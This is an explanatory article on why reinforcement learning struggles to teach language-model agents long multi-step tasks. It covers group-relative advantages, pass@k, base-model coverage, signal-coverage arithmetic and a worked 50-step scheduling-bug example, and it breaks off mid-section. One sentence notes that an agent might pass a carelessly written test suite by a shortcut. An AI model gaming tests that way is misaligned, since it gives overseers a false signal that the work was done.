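# Exploration limits in training language-model agents on long tasks

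## How a language-model agent learns from trial and error

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, through which it can act. An agent can be trained through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Exploration limits restrict what it can learn this way, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model happens to produce. This hardly matters on an easy arithmetic problem, since a few tries will usually include a correct one. On a task with many steps and a single score at the end, thousands of tries may all fail, leaving no successful behavior to strengthen.

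### The agent loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program sends the model a text containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies either with a final message to the user, which ends the cycle, or with a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool request, the program runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The text therefore grows with every tool call, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls can exhaust its context window, the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once.

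Researchers usually call one pass through this cycle a turn. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the history the model sees at turn t as h_t = (x, o_1, a_1, …, o_t), where x is the task, each o is an observation (what a tool returned) and each a is an action the model took. The model then samples its next action from π(a | h_t). Here π is the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible next output a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and its record is called a trajectory.

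A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps or turns it needs. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that much of the earlier reinforcement learning on language models had a horizon of one. The model saw a prompt and wrote a response, and the episode ended. An agent acts many times and sees only the part of its surroundings that its commands return. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. One model took an average of 83.7 turns on the software tasks that Hou and colleagues used for training.

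### The training loop

Training starts from a base model, which here means the model before the reinforcement learning in question begins. This model has often already had some fine-tuning on worked examples after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

Each training step takes a batch of tasks, has the current policy attempt each one several times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable. The next step repeats this with the adjusted model. For agents, the score is most often an outcome reward, which is given only at the end of a rollout and is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on mathematics, coding and logic problems used 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The reward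 depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format.

"Better" needs a standard of comparison, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each rollout with the other rollouts of the same task. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1, …, r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

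A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. A further term in the method, called clipping, limits how far one update can move the policy.

Suppose the policy attempts one task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. So training pushes the model toward what it did in each successful rollout more strongly than it pushes it away from what it did in each failed one. Other results for a group of eight are as follows.

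| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect on the model's update. When the success rate in a group is p, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), and *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that this grows without bound as p approaches zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division.

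The top row of the table, where all eight rollouts fail, matters most for exploration. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to make the result 0 instead of undefined. The model learns nothing about the task from the group, however much computation the attempts used. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't change this. Many versions of GRPO also penalize the model for drifting away from a reference copy, and that penalty still acts on a group of failures, but it carries no information about how to succeed. A group of eight successes gives no signal either, but this matters less because the model can already do the task.

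Switching to a different algorithm does not fully solve this problem. *T1* (2026), which describes training an agent to work in a computer terminal, reports trying GRPO and then settling on an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), partly because groups on its hard tasks usually had no contrast in reward. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and it measures each rollout against that prediction. A failed rollout can therefore score below the prediction even when every other rollout in its group failed. This signal only moves the model away from what it tried, without indicating what would have worked, and it fades as the critic learns to predict failure. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that common algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, make no progress if the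 starting model almost never produces rewarded behavior.

Even groups with successful rollouts give an imprecise learning signal on long tasks, because GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a failed rollout gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. These errors in assigning credit partly average out over many rollouts. They are a separate problem from exploration, but the two are easy to confuse because both slow learning on long tasks.

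### Exploration and pass@k

In this setting, exploration is the range of behavior that sampling from the policy produces. Classical reinforcement learning has many techniques for making a system try unfamiliar things, such as bonus rewards for reaching new situations, but standard language-model training mostly relies on the randomness of sampling.

That randomness applies to tokens, and different tokens can produce the same behavior. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that operates a phone by tapping the screen. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, can lead the agent to tap different points on the same button, and eight such rollouts explore only one course of action.

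The usual measure of what sampling can reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counting the c successes among them, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. For the group above, with two successes in eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)^4, gives 0.68, and on average it comes out too low.

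A model can solve many more problems when it gets several attempts at each. The code model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem. Reinforcement learning depends on this difference, because tasks that the model solves sometimes but not reliably yield groups of attempts with both successes and failures. How often a group of a given size will contain both can be calculated with simple probability, as shown later.

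### Starting from random play and starting from a prior

Much of reinforcement learning's reputation for discovery comes from board games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, started with no knowledge of the game and learned by playing against itself, beginning with completely random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and that it developed unconventional strategies and new moves. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess and shogi as well as Go. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it went from random play to a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours, with no knowledge beyond the rules.

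Starting from random play worked for AlphaGo Zero but would not work for a language-model agent, largely because of the reward. A game of Go between two copies of one network produces a winner and a loser however badly both play, so the network can learn from the first game, and its opponent improves as it does. AlphaGo Zero also combined its network with a search algorithm that looked ahead from each position. A software task has no such opponent, and typing random characters into a command line will not repair a program in any practical number of attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues also point to the number of possible action sequences, which they put on the order of 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for a language model.

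Language models get around this because pretraining gives them a prior, so they do not start at random. The prior is the base model's probabilities over behaviors, which determine what it tries first and most often. Given a failing program, the model tends to open the relevant files, read the error message and propose an edit in valid code. The prior narrows the search from all possible outputs to a small region where successes are common enough to find. The model behind *DeepSeek-R1* scored 15.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems before its reinforcement learning began and 77.9% by the end.

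The same concentration restricts the search. The more probability the prior places on familiar approaches, the less it leaves for unfamiliar ones, and most training runs never try an approach that the base model would take once in a hundred thousand rollouts. The *DeepSeek-R1* run made five million attempts, but it passed over its questions only 1.6 times on average, so each question received about 26 attempts. A solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would most likely never have appeared for its own question. Training could still make that solution more likely indirectly, because success on other questions changes the policy and therefore what it tries next. This indirect route is the main way for training to get beyond the base model's initial habits, and researchers dispute whether it ever yields abilities that the base model lacked.

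*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyzes how much the starting point matters by comparing a response's probability under the target policy with its probability under the base model. The largest ratio of the first to the second is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the base model before a high reward appears by chance. For a simplified class of models, the paper proves that any algorithm that accesses the model by sampling from it needs at least about that many samples, up to a ceiling that depends on how tightly training ties the policy to its starting point. Deliberately searching for novel responses can greatly reduce how many have to be scored, but the algorithm still has to generate them.

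A system can discover new strategies even if it first learns from human examples. Yue and colleagues cite the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol as a strategy that a machine discovered on its own. That system predated AlphaGo Zero, and Silver and Hassabis note that those earlier versions first trained on thousands of human games. AlphaGo had a dependable signal about which departures from human play were worth keeping, but an agent with one distant reward often lacks such a signal.

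### A repair task of 50 steps

An imaginary task illustrates these quantities and will serve as a recurring example. A scheduling program books appointments an hour late in the weeks when the clocks change. To fix it, an agent has to reproduce the bug, trace it through several modules to a shared time function, rewrite that function, and then correct every other part of the program that relied on the old behavior. In this example, the repair takes 50 steps, each of which depends on the ones before. A test suite runs at the end, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A rollout that completes only the first 49 steps therefore gets 0, the same as one that edits the wrong file at the start.

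*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyzes the simplest version of such a task, a chain of H steps in which the policy has only H turns and takes the right action with probability ε on each, so a rollout succeeds with probability ε^H. For the 50-step repair, a policy that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 61% of rollouts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 7.7%. At 90%, it succeeds in 0.5%, or one rollout in 194, so most groups of eight rollouts would contain only failures.

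Real agents can recover from some mistakes that the formula counts as failures. An agent that mistypes a file name sees the error and tries again, so ε is best read as the chance of eventually completing a step, counting retries. Steps also differ in difficulty. If 49 of the steps each succeed 99% of the time and the remaining one requires an idea that the model has once in a thousand rollouts, the whole repair succeeds about once in 1,600 rollouts. That is less often than if every step succeeded 90% of the time. The low rate comes from a single gap in the prior, so more care on the other 49 steps would hardly help.

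## Measuring what the base model can already do

Training can only reinforce what the model produces when sampled, so the first step is to run the base model many times on every candidate task, under the same conditions as training, and count the successes. With n attempts at a task, the formula from the previous section estimates pass@k for every k up to n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated measurements, because each set of k attempts out of the n is itself a valid sample of k attempts.

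Success counts for individual tasks matter more than the average over a benchmark. An average pass@1 of 10% could come from a model that solves every task one time in ten, or from one that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second model's rollouts would give GRPO no learning signal, because all rollouts in a group would get the same reward.

A success rate also depends on the setup used to measure it. Base models often fail to follow the expected answer format, for instance, so a clearer prompt can raise the rate without any training. The temperature, the tools and the limit on turns affect it too.

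### What zero successes means

Suppose the model fails all 64 attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^64, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.046. So the 64 failures show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 4.6%. For n failures in n attempts, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
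| --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

A model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. In a set of 500 such tasks, about 263 would look impossible after 64 attempts each, although a few hundred attempts at each during training would probably produce successes on most of them.

Any claim about what a model can do should include a number of attempts. A model's capability boundary is the set of tasks it solves at least once within a stated, large number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, call the observed version of this set "empirical support". In n attempts, a task with success rate s enters the set with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, which is about 63% when s equals 1/n and falls quickly as s drops below 1/n. They point out that a language model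 gives every possible text some positive probability, so without a limit on attempts the boundary would include everything.

### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues set off the current debate by comparing this boundary before and after training. They sampled publicly available models that others had trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, along with the model each one started from. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, a hard high-school competition. They ran similar comparisons on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images.

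With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better everywhere. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. This reversal occurred even for models with very strong results on AIME 2024, where the trained model began nearly 30 points ahead. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

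They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Across six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. More rollouts per prompt helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to restore the variety that training had removed, closed only part of the gap.

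A further test asked whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model. It used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | the prompt and all earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text unsurprising. The base model gave the trained model's answers about the same perplexity as the more predictable of its own answers, which Yue and colleagues took as evidence that it would have been likely to write them itself.

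This is the weakest part of the case. The test used two problems, with 16 responses per problem from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a decisive step that the model is unlikely to take. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in 10,000, it reduces the probability of the whole solution by a factor of 10,000 but raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

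Distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger one, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model at every k they tested. The model's size therefore didn't prevent it from solving a wider range of problems, but it needed solutions that its own sampling had not supplied.

Wu and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training the same base model on the same problems, either with reinforcement learning or by imitation of worked solutions. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt per question (40.8% versus 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%).

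A question-by-question comparison used between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question for most models. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that its base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Some questions with success rates near 1/n, where n is the number of attempts, will show up as gains or losses by luck, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The pattern was weaker in larger models. One with 14 billion parameters gained 8 questions and lost 23.

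Training often made the model much more reliable. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL solved 96% with one attempt each and its base model solved 12%, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. So training did expand the range of questions the model could solve on some kinds of puzzle, but across all the questions, that range lost more than it gained.

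### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k on mathematics problems counts a correct final answer, however the model reached it. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model with varied outputs could therefore score well at large k without being able to solve the problems.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning written before it, the chain of thought (CoT), are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had another language model check each one several times. They then compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The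 ordinary pass@k curves crossed as before, but on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-pass@k up to k = 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also offer an explanation of how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage on average and unsound reasoning a negative one. The proof assumes large groups that contain both successes and failures, so it doesn't cover tasks on which every rollout fails.

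This reply weakens the original result without overturning it. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva even by the stricter measure, perhaps because that benchmark contains many physics questions and the training problems were all mathematics. The checker was a fairly small model that could make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the reasoning themselves, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, and for 5 out of 6 of the hardest AIME 2024 problems. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes weren't all guesses.

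The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where guessing is an even less likely explanation because a solution has to pass a set of tests. Tests also make guessing unlikely in the scheduling repair from the previous section. An agent won't pass a thorough test suite by luck, although it may pass a carelessly written one by some shortcut.

### Twenty steps at even odds

Another objection is about what the measurements imply for long tasks, even if they are accurate. Suppose a strategy takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole strategy about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the strategy works 82% of the time. The strategy was "within the base model" all along in the sense that its probability was never zero, but it was too rare to find by sampling in practice.

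Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. They say their finding matters because base models succeeded at realistic values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. By that standard, the 20-step strategy is outside the base model's boundary, and training that makes it reliable expands that boundary. Their benchmarks could hardly have shown this effect, since each problem calls for a single response and the base models solved many of them within a few hundred tries. They suggest that multi-turn interaction might produce different results.

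The objection leaves open how the training would work. A million attempts at the full strategy would yield about one success, so outcome reward on that task alone would barely improve the model. The improvement would have to come from other training, such as on shorter tasks that use the same steps. The model would complete a task with five of these steps about once in 32 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. This works only if the steps carry over from one task to another and the base model can already perform each of them some of the time. In the 50-step repair, practice on easier bugs might well raise the success rate per step from 90% to 99%. It would help much less with a single step that needs an idea the model almost never produces.

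### The cost of going beyond the base model

Mathematical results make the distinction between rare and practically unreachable behavior more precise. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a simplified language model that writes responses of N tokens, choosing each from V possibilities. Each prompt has only one correct response. The model is linear, so training adjusts only its last layer and leaves its internal representation of the text fixed. A margin γ measures how clearly the ideal model would separate the right next token from the wrong ones.

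Take a prompt for which the base model produces the correct response with probability α. To raise that probability to 1 − ε, their version of policy-gradient training (the family that includes PPO and GRPO) needs on the order of

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The cost is thus roughly proportional to how long one would wait for a first success. At α = 1/1,000 this is affordable. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu treat a prompt as "on support" when α shrinks no faster than a polynomial in the length of the response, and as "off support" when the base model does little better than uniform guessing. Off support, α is close to 1/V^N and the cost grows exponentially with length. With only two choices at each of 50 steps, 1/α is already about 10^15.

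The same problem limits average performance over many prompts. Getting the average error below ε depends on the success rate that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts, which the paper calls the likelihood quantile. Someone who wants an agent to fail on at most 5% of tasks should therefore look at the task with the fifth-lowest success rate out of a hundred. If the base model solves that task once in 1,000 attempts, the number of attempts needed is manageable. If it does no better than guessing, training with outcome rewards may require exponentially many attempts, and provably no algorithm limited to outcome rewards can avoid this in the worst case. A better pretraining method doesn't remove the barrier either, unless it has enough data to make the base model accurate.

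Process rewards can avoid this exponential search by scoring each step as the model takes it. In this analysis, they show after every token whether the response is correct so far, so the model can find the right token at one position before moving to the next. The worst-case search then takes about N × V attempts instead of V^N. For 50 steps with two choices each, the search takes about 100 attempts. In the paper's simulations, prompts on which the base model had almost no chance of success stayed at zero under outcome rewards and improved under process rewards. The calculation assumes that partial work can be judged perfectly, which is rarely possible in real tasks, as the section on intermediate progress discusses.

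The assumptions matter for agents. A broken program usually has many acceptable repairs, so assuming a single correct response makes success look rarer than it is. A full network, unlike the linear model, can also change its internal representations during training. The exponential cost is a worst case and may not apply where tasks share useful structure. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu checked one real pair, Qwen3-8B and its base model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Post-training raised the likelihood quantile over most of the range, but the estimate was zero for both models on the hardest part of the set.

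### Losing coverage while reward rises

Training can lose abilities that the base model already has. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's coverage as the average number of samples needed to obtain one of the best possible responses, so lower is better. The paper constructs a single-prompt example in which the base model gives a best response at least one time in six. Training with REINFORCE, the simple method on which PPO and GRPO build, increases the average reward at every step. However, the probability of a best response falls for a long stretch until it is exponentially small, and recovering takes exponentially many training steps.

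Training can nearly eliminate the best response even when updates are calculated exactly instead of from random samples, so bad luck in sampling isn't the cause. Each update strengthens a response in proportion to both its current probability and how good it is. A common response with a decent reward can therefore gain probability faster than a rarer one with the best reward. Once the best response has almost disappeared, it contributes almost nothing to later updates.

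The construction needs more than two levels of reward. With one prompt and a pass-or-fail score, the average reward is the probability of success, so one can't rise while the other falls. The theorem therefore applies most directly to training that gives partial credit. With pass-or-fail scores on many tasks, the average can still rise while success on some tasks disappears, as the crossing curves show, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

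The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the base model, does not prevent the collapse. A strong penalty limits improvement, and one weak enough to allow a large improvement starts to pull the model back only after most of the coverage is gone. Huang and colleagues propose reference resets, which periodically replace the reference copy with the latest version of the model. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, and many small changes add up to a large one. They prove that if training solves each stage accurately enough, on most prompts every intermediate policy gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. Full guarantees on the amount of computation again require a linear model.

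Resets are meant to protect the base model's existing coverage, but learning still gets harder as that coverage gets worse. Resets also don't always preserve coverage in practice. The ProRL training that gained 48 questions and lost 175 included periodic resets.

### What the pretraining data puts there

Experiments on ordinary models can't show whether a model fails because it lacks a skill, since outsiders rarely know what the pretraining data contained. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on data they had generated. The tasks were crafting puzzles in which the agent combines ingredients over several turns to make a target item, using recipes it has to remember from training. Short tasks took one to five steps, middle-length tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine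 or more.

A model trained only on short tasks had a pass@8 of 93.1% on new short tasks, 0.8% on middle-length tasks and zero on long ones. Knowing the individual steps did not enable it to chain them. When the researchers added 5% of the available middle-length examples, about 2% of the enlarged training set, pass@8 on middle-length tasks rose to 51.9%.

Long tasks responded less sharply. Adding 5% of the long examples, or about 0.9% of the training set, gave a pass@8 of 11.5% on long tasks. The paper compares this with zero for the model trained only on short tasks, but a closer comparison is the model trained on all the short and middle-length examples and no long ones, which reached 2.7%. Adding half of the long examples gave 78.5%. The results were also inconsistent across runs. Average success on middle-length tasks was 41.6% with 5% of the long examples and 87.7% with none, so the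 exact size of any one effect is uncertain. Still, a small amount of long-task data in pretraining clearly affected what sampling could later find.

Men and colleagues next varied the quality of the pretraining data and applied GRPO to the resulting models. Some examples in the data followed one of four sound planning patterns, which worked through the recipes before acting. Others skipped the planning and chose a poor action. The table gives the average success rate in percent over short, medium-length and long test tasks.

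| Pretraining patterns | Before GRPO | After GRPO on short tasks | After GRPO on middle-length tasks | After GRPO on long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 sound | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 sound, 4 poor | 26.1 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| 4 sound, 8 poor | 15.2 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 13.6 |

The paper uses these results to divide training conditions into three regions. Post-training is unnecessary where all the patterns the model knows work about equally well, as in the top row. It is effective where good and bad patterns compete and the model succeeds often enough for reward to distinguish them, as in the middle row. It is unsupported where better patterns exist in the model but the algorithm can't find them, as with the two longer kinds of task in the bottom row. The boundaries depend on the training method. On-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades each token written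 by the model being trained, raised the bottom row to about 34% for all three lengths of training task. A later section covers it as a remedy.

The bottom row also shows a weakness in pass@k as a measure of what a base model contains. Before GRPO, that model solved none of the 480 long test tasks in eight attempts each. Those 3,840 failures put its average success rate on long tasks below about 0.08%. Yet its training data included the sound patterns, and after GRPO on short tasks alone, with no teacher, it solved nine of the long ones. Men and colleagues therefore argue that pass@k becomes a less accurate guide to a model's upper limit as tasks get longer. Their model is tiny and its longest tasks take about 13 steps, but the reasoning applies more strongly to a 50-step repair. If the base model never completes the whole repair, it is worth measuring separately how often it reproduces the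 bug, finds the shared time function and rewrites that function correctly.

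## Working out whether a run will see any reward

Measured success rates allow a forecast of how much a training run can learn, at least at its start. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, define a task's signal coverage as the probability that a group of rollouts contains both a success and a failure, which group-relative training needs in order to learn. (The coverage in Huang and colleagues' theory is a different quantity, the number of samples needed for a best response.)

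### From success rate to group size

Suppose each of n rollouts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All of them succeed with probability p^n and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Every other outcome is mixed, so

signal coverage = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

On a hard task p^n is negligible. Dropping it and solving for n gives the group size needed for a target coverage τ:

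n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

For the 50-step repair at 90% success per step, p is about 0.5%. Signal coverage with 8 rollouts per group is then about 4%, so about 24 out of 25 groups give the policy no learning signal. Raising coverage to 80% would take about 312 rollouts per group. At 95% success per step, p is 7.7%, so 8 rollouts give 47% coverage and 21 are enough for 80%.

| Success rate per step | Whole repair (p) | Signal coverage, n = 8 | Signal coverage, n = 32 | Rollouts for 80% |
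| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 61% | 98% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 47% | 92% | 21 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% | 15% | 312 |
| 99%, but one step at 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.5% | 2% | about 2,600 |

Signal coverage, the share of groups that contain both successes and failures, is highest at a success rate of 50% and falls equally on both sides, so a task the model almost always solves provides as little signal as one it almost always fails. With groups of eight, *ThinkPrior* (2026) puts coverage at 99.2% for a success rate of 50% and 33.7% for a rate of 5% or 95%. *DRIFT* (2026) treats success rates between 20% and 80% as the dependable range, because at least 83.2% of groups there are mixed.

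The expected number of mixed groups in a batch is the sum of its tasks' signal coverages. With groups of eight, a batch of 64 tasks like the repair at 90% per step would contain two or three mixed groups. Putting the batch's average success rate into the formula instead is a mistake. If a model always solves a tenth of its tasks and never solves the rest, the average of 10% would give a signal coverage of 57%, but the true coverage is zero.

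The forecast's accuracy also depends on the pilot measurement. One success in 64 attempts suggests a success rate of 1.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 8.4%, so the group size needed for 80% signal coverage could be anywhere from 19 to about 4,000. A pilot this small is enough to identify at-risk tasks but not to choose group sizes for them.

The per-step success rate, p, changes during training. If practice on other bugs raises it from 90% to 95%, signal coverage for the repair rises from 4% to 47%, even if no attempt at that repair has succeeded yet. A low forecast for one task therefore matters less when the batch also includes easier tasks that use the same skills.

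### Where the independence assumptions fail

The coverage formula assumes that rollouts of the same task succeed or fail independently. This is nearly true when each rollout runs in its own fresh copy of the environment, since each is a separate sample from the same policy. The assumption no longer holds when rollouts share a server, because one crash can make half a group fail at once.

Calculating p from a per-step success rate requires the much stronger assumption that every step succeeds at the same rate, whatever happened before it. Real tasks differ, in part because agents can recover from errors. The exponent must be the number of steps the task requires, which can be far smaller than the number in the logs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into 80 operations. At 90% per step, an exponent of 20 gives a 12% chance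 of success and an exponent of 80 gives 0.02%, because the second calculation counts every retry as another chance to fail the task.

Steps also fail for shared reasons. An agent that misreads the scheduling bug at the start will get many later steps wrong as a result. In the extreme, a policy could average 90% per step by getting every step right in nine rollouts out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth. Its success rate would be 90%, but the formula gives 0.5%.

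Accuracy can also fall as tasks get longer, which makes a formula based on accuracy at short tasks predict too much success. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on worked examples of 4-step tasks until it solved them perfectly. The model solved 25% of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks, although the formula would predict perfect results at any length from its 100% accuracy on 4-step tasks. Given a correct history up to each point, it chose the right next action 68.8% of the time on 8-step tasks and 50.4% on 16-step tasks. The same experiment also shows that the formula can predict too little success, since 0.688^8 is only 5%, a fifth of the model's actual success rate on 8-step tasks.

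*h1* (2025), which chains grade-school mathematics problems, likewise concludes that better accuracy on single problems may not lead to success on long chains. So it's better to count whole-task successes directly when there are any. For tasks with no successes in the pilot, the product of the per-step success rates is a rough substitute.

### One success among many failures

Even a mixed group may not teach the model very reliably. With k successes out of n, the GRPO formula gives each success an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(n − k)). If only one attempt succeeds, it gets √(n − 1) and each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). In a group of eight, these are the +2.65 and −0.38 in the first section's table, a ratio of seven to one in magnitude.

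The squares of the advantages in any mixed group add up to n, however many rollouts succeeded. (*ThinkPrior* gets n − 1 because it defines the standard deviation slightly differently.) By this measure, a group with one success affects the model as much as an evenly split group. But in a group of eight with one success, seven-eighths of the total comes from the successful rollout, and training reinforces everything else the agent did in it. If the agent opened three irrelevant files before repairing the time function, it becomes more likely to open them again.

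On hard tasks, a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, usually contains only one success. For the repair at 90% success per step, this is true of 98% of mixed groups of eight. Larger groups help with this too, even though they raise the advantage of a lone success when it occurs. At a success rate of 5%, going from 8 rollouts to 32 lowers the share of mixed groups with a single success from 83% to 40%.

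The number of rollouts needed depends on the criterion. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the average gradient (the direction and size of the update) from a group of a given size with that from a very large group. For a task solved 5% of the time, 8 rollouts give about half of the large-group gradient, and reaching 95% of it takes 69. The coverage formula measures only the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, which is 81% for this task with 32 rollouts.

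### Are hard tasks harmful or only starved?

One response to low signal coverage is to drop the hard tasks, and an influential early result seemed to support this. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores. The agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated apps, such as email, payments and music, through 457 functions. Tests then check that the agent made the required changes to the apps' data and no others.

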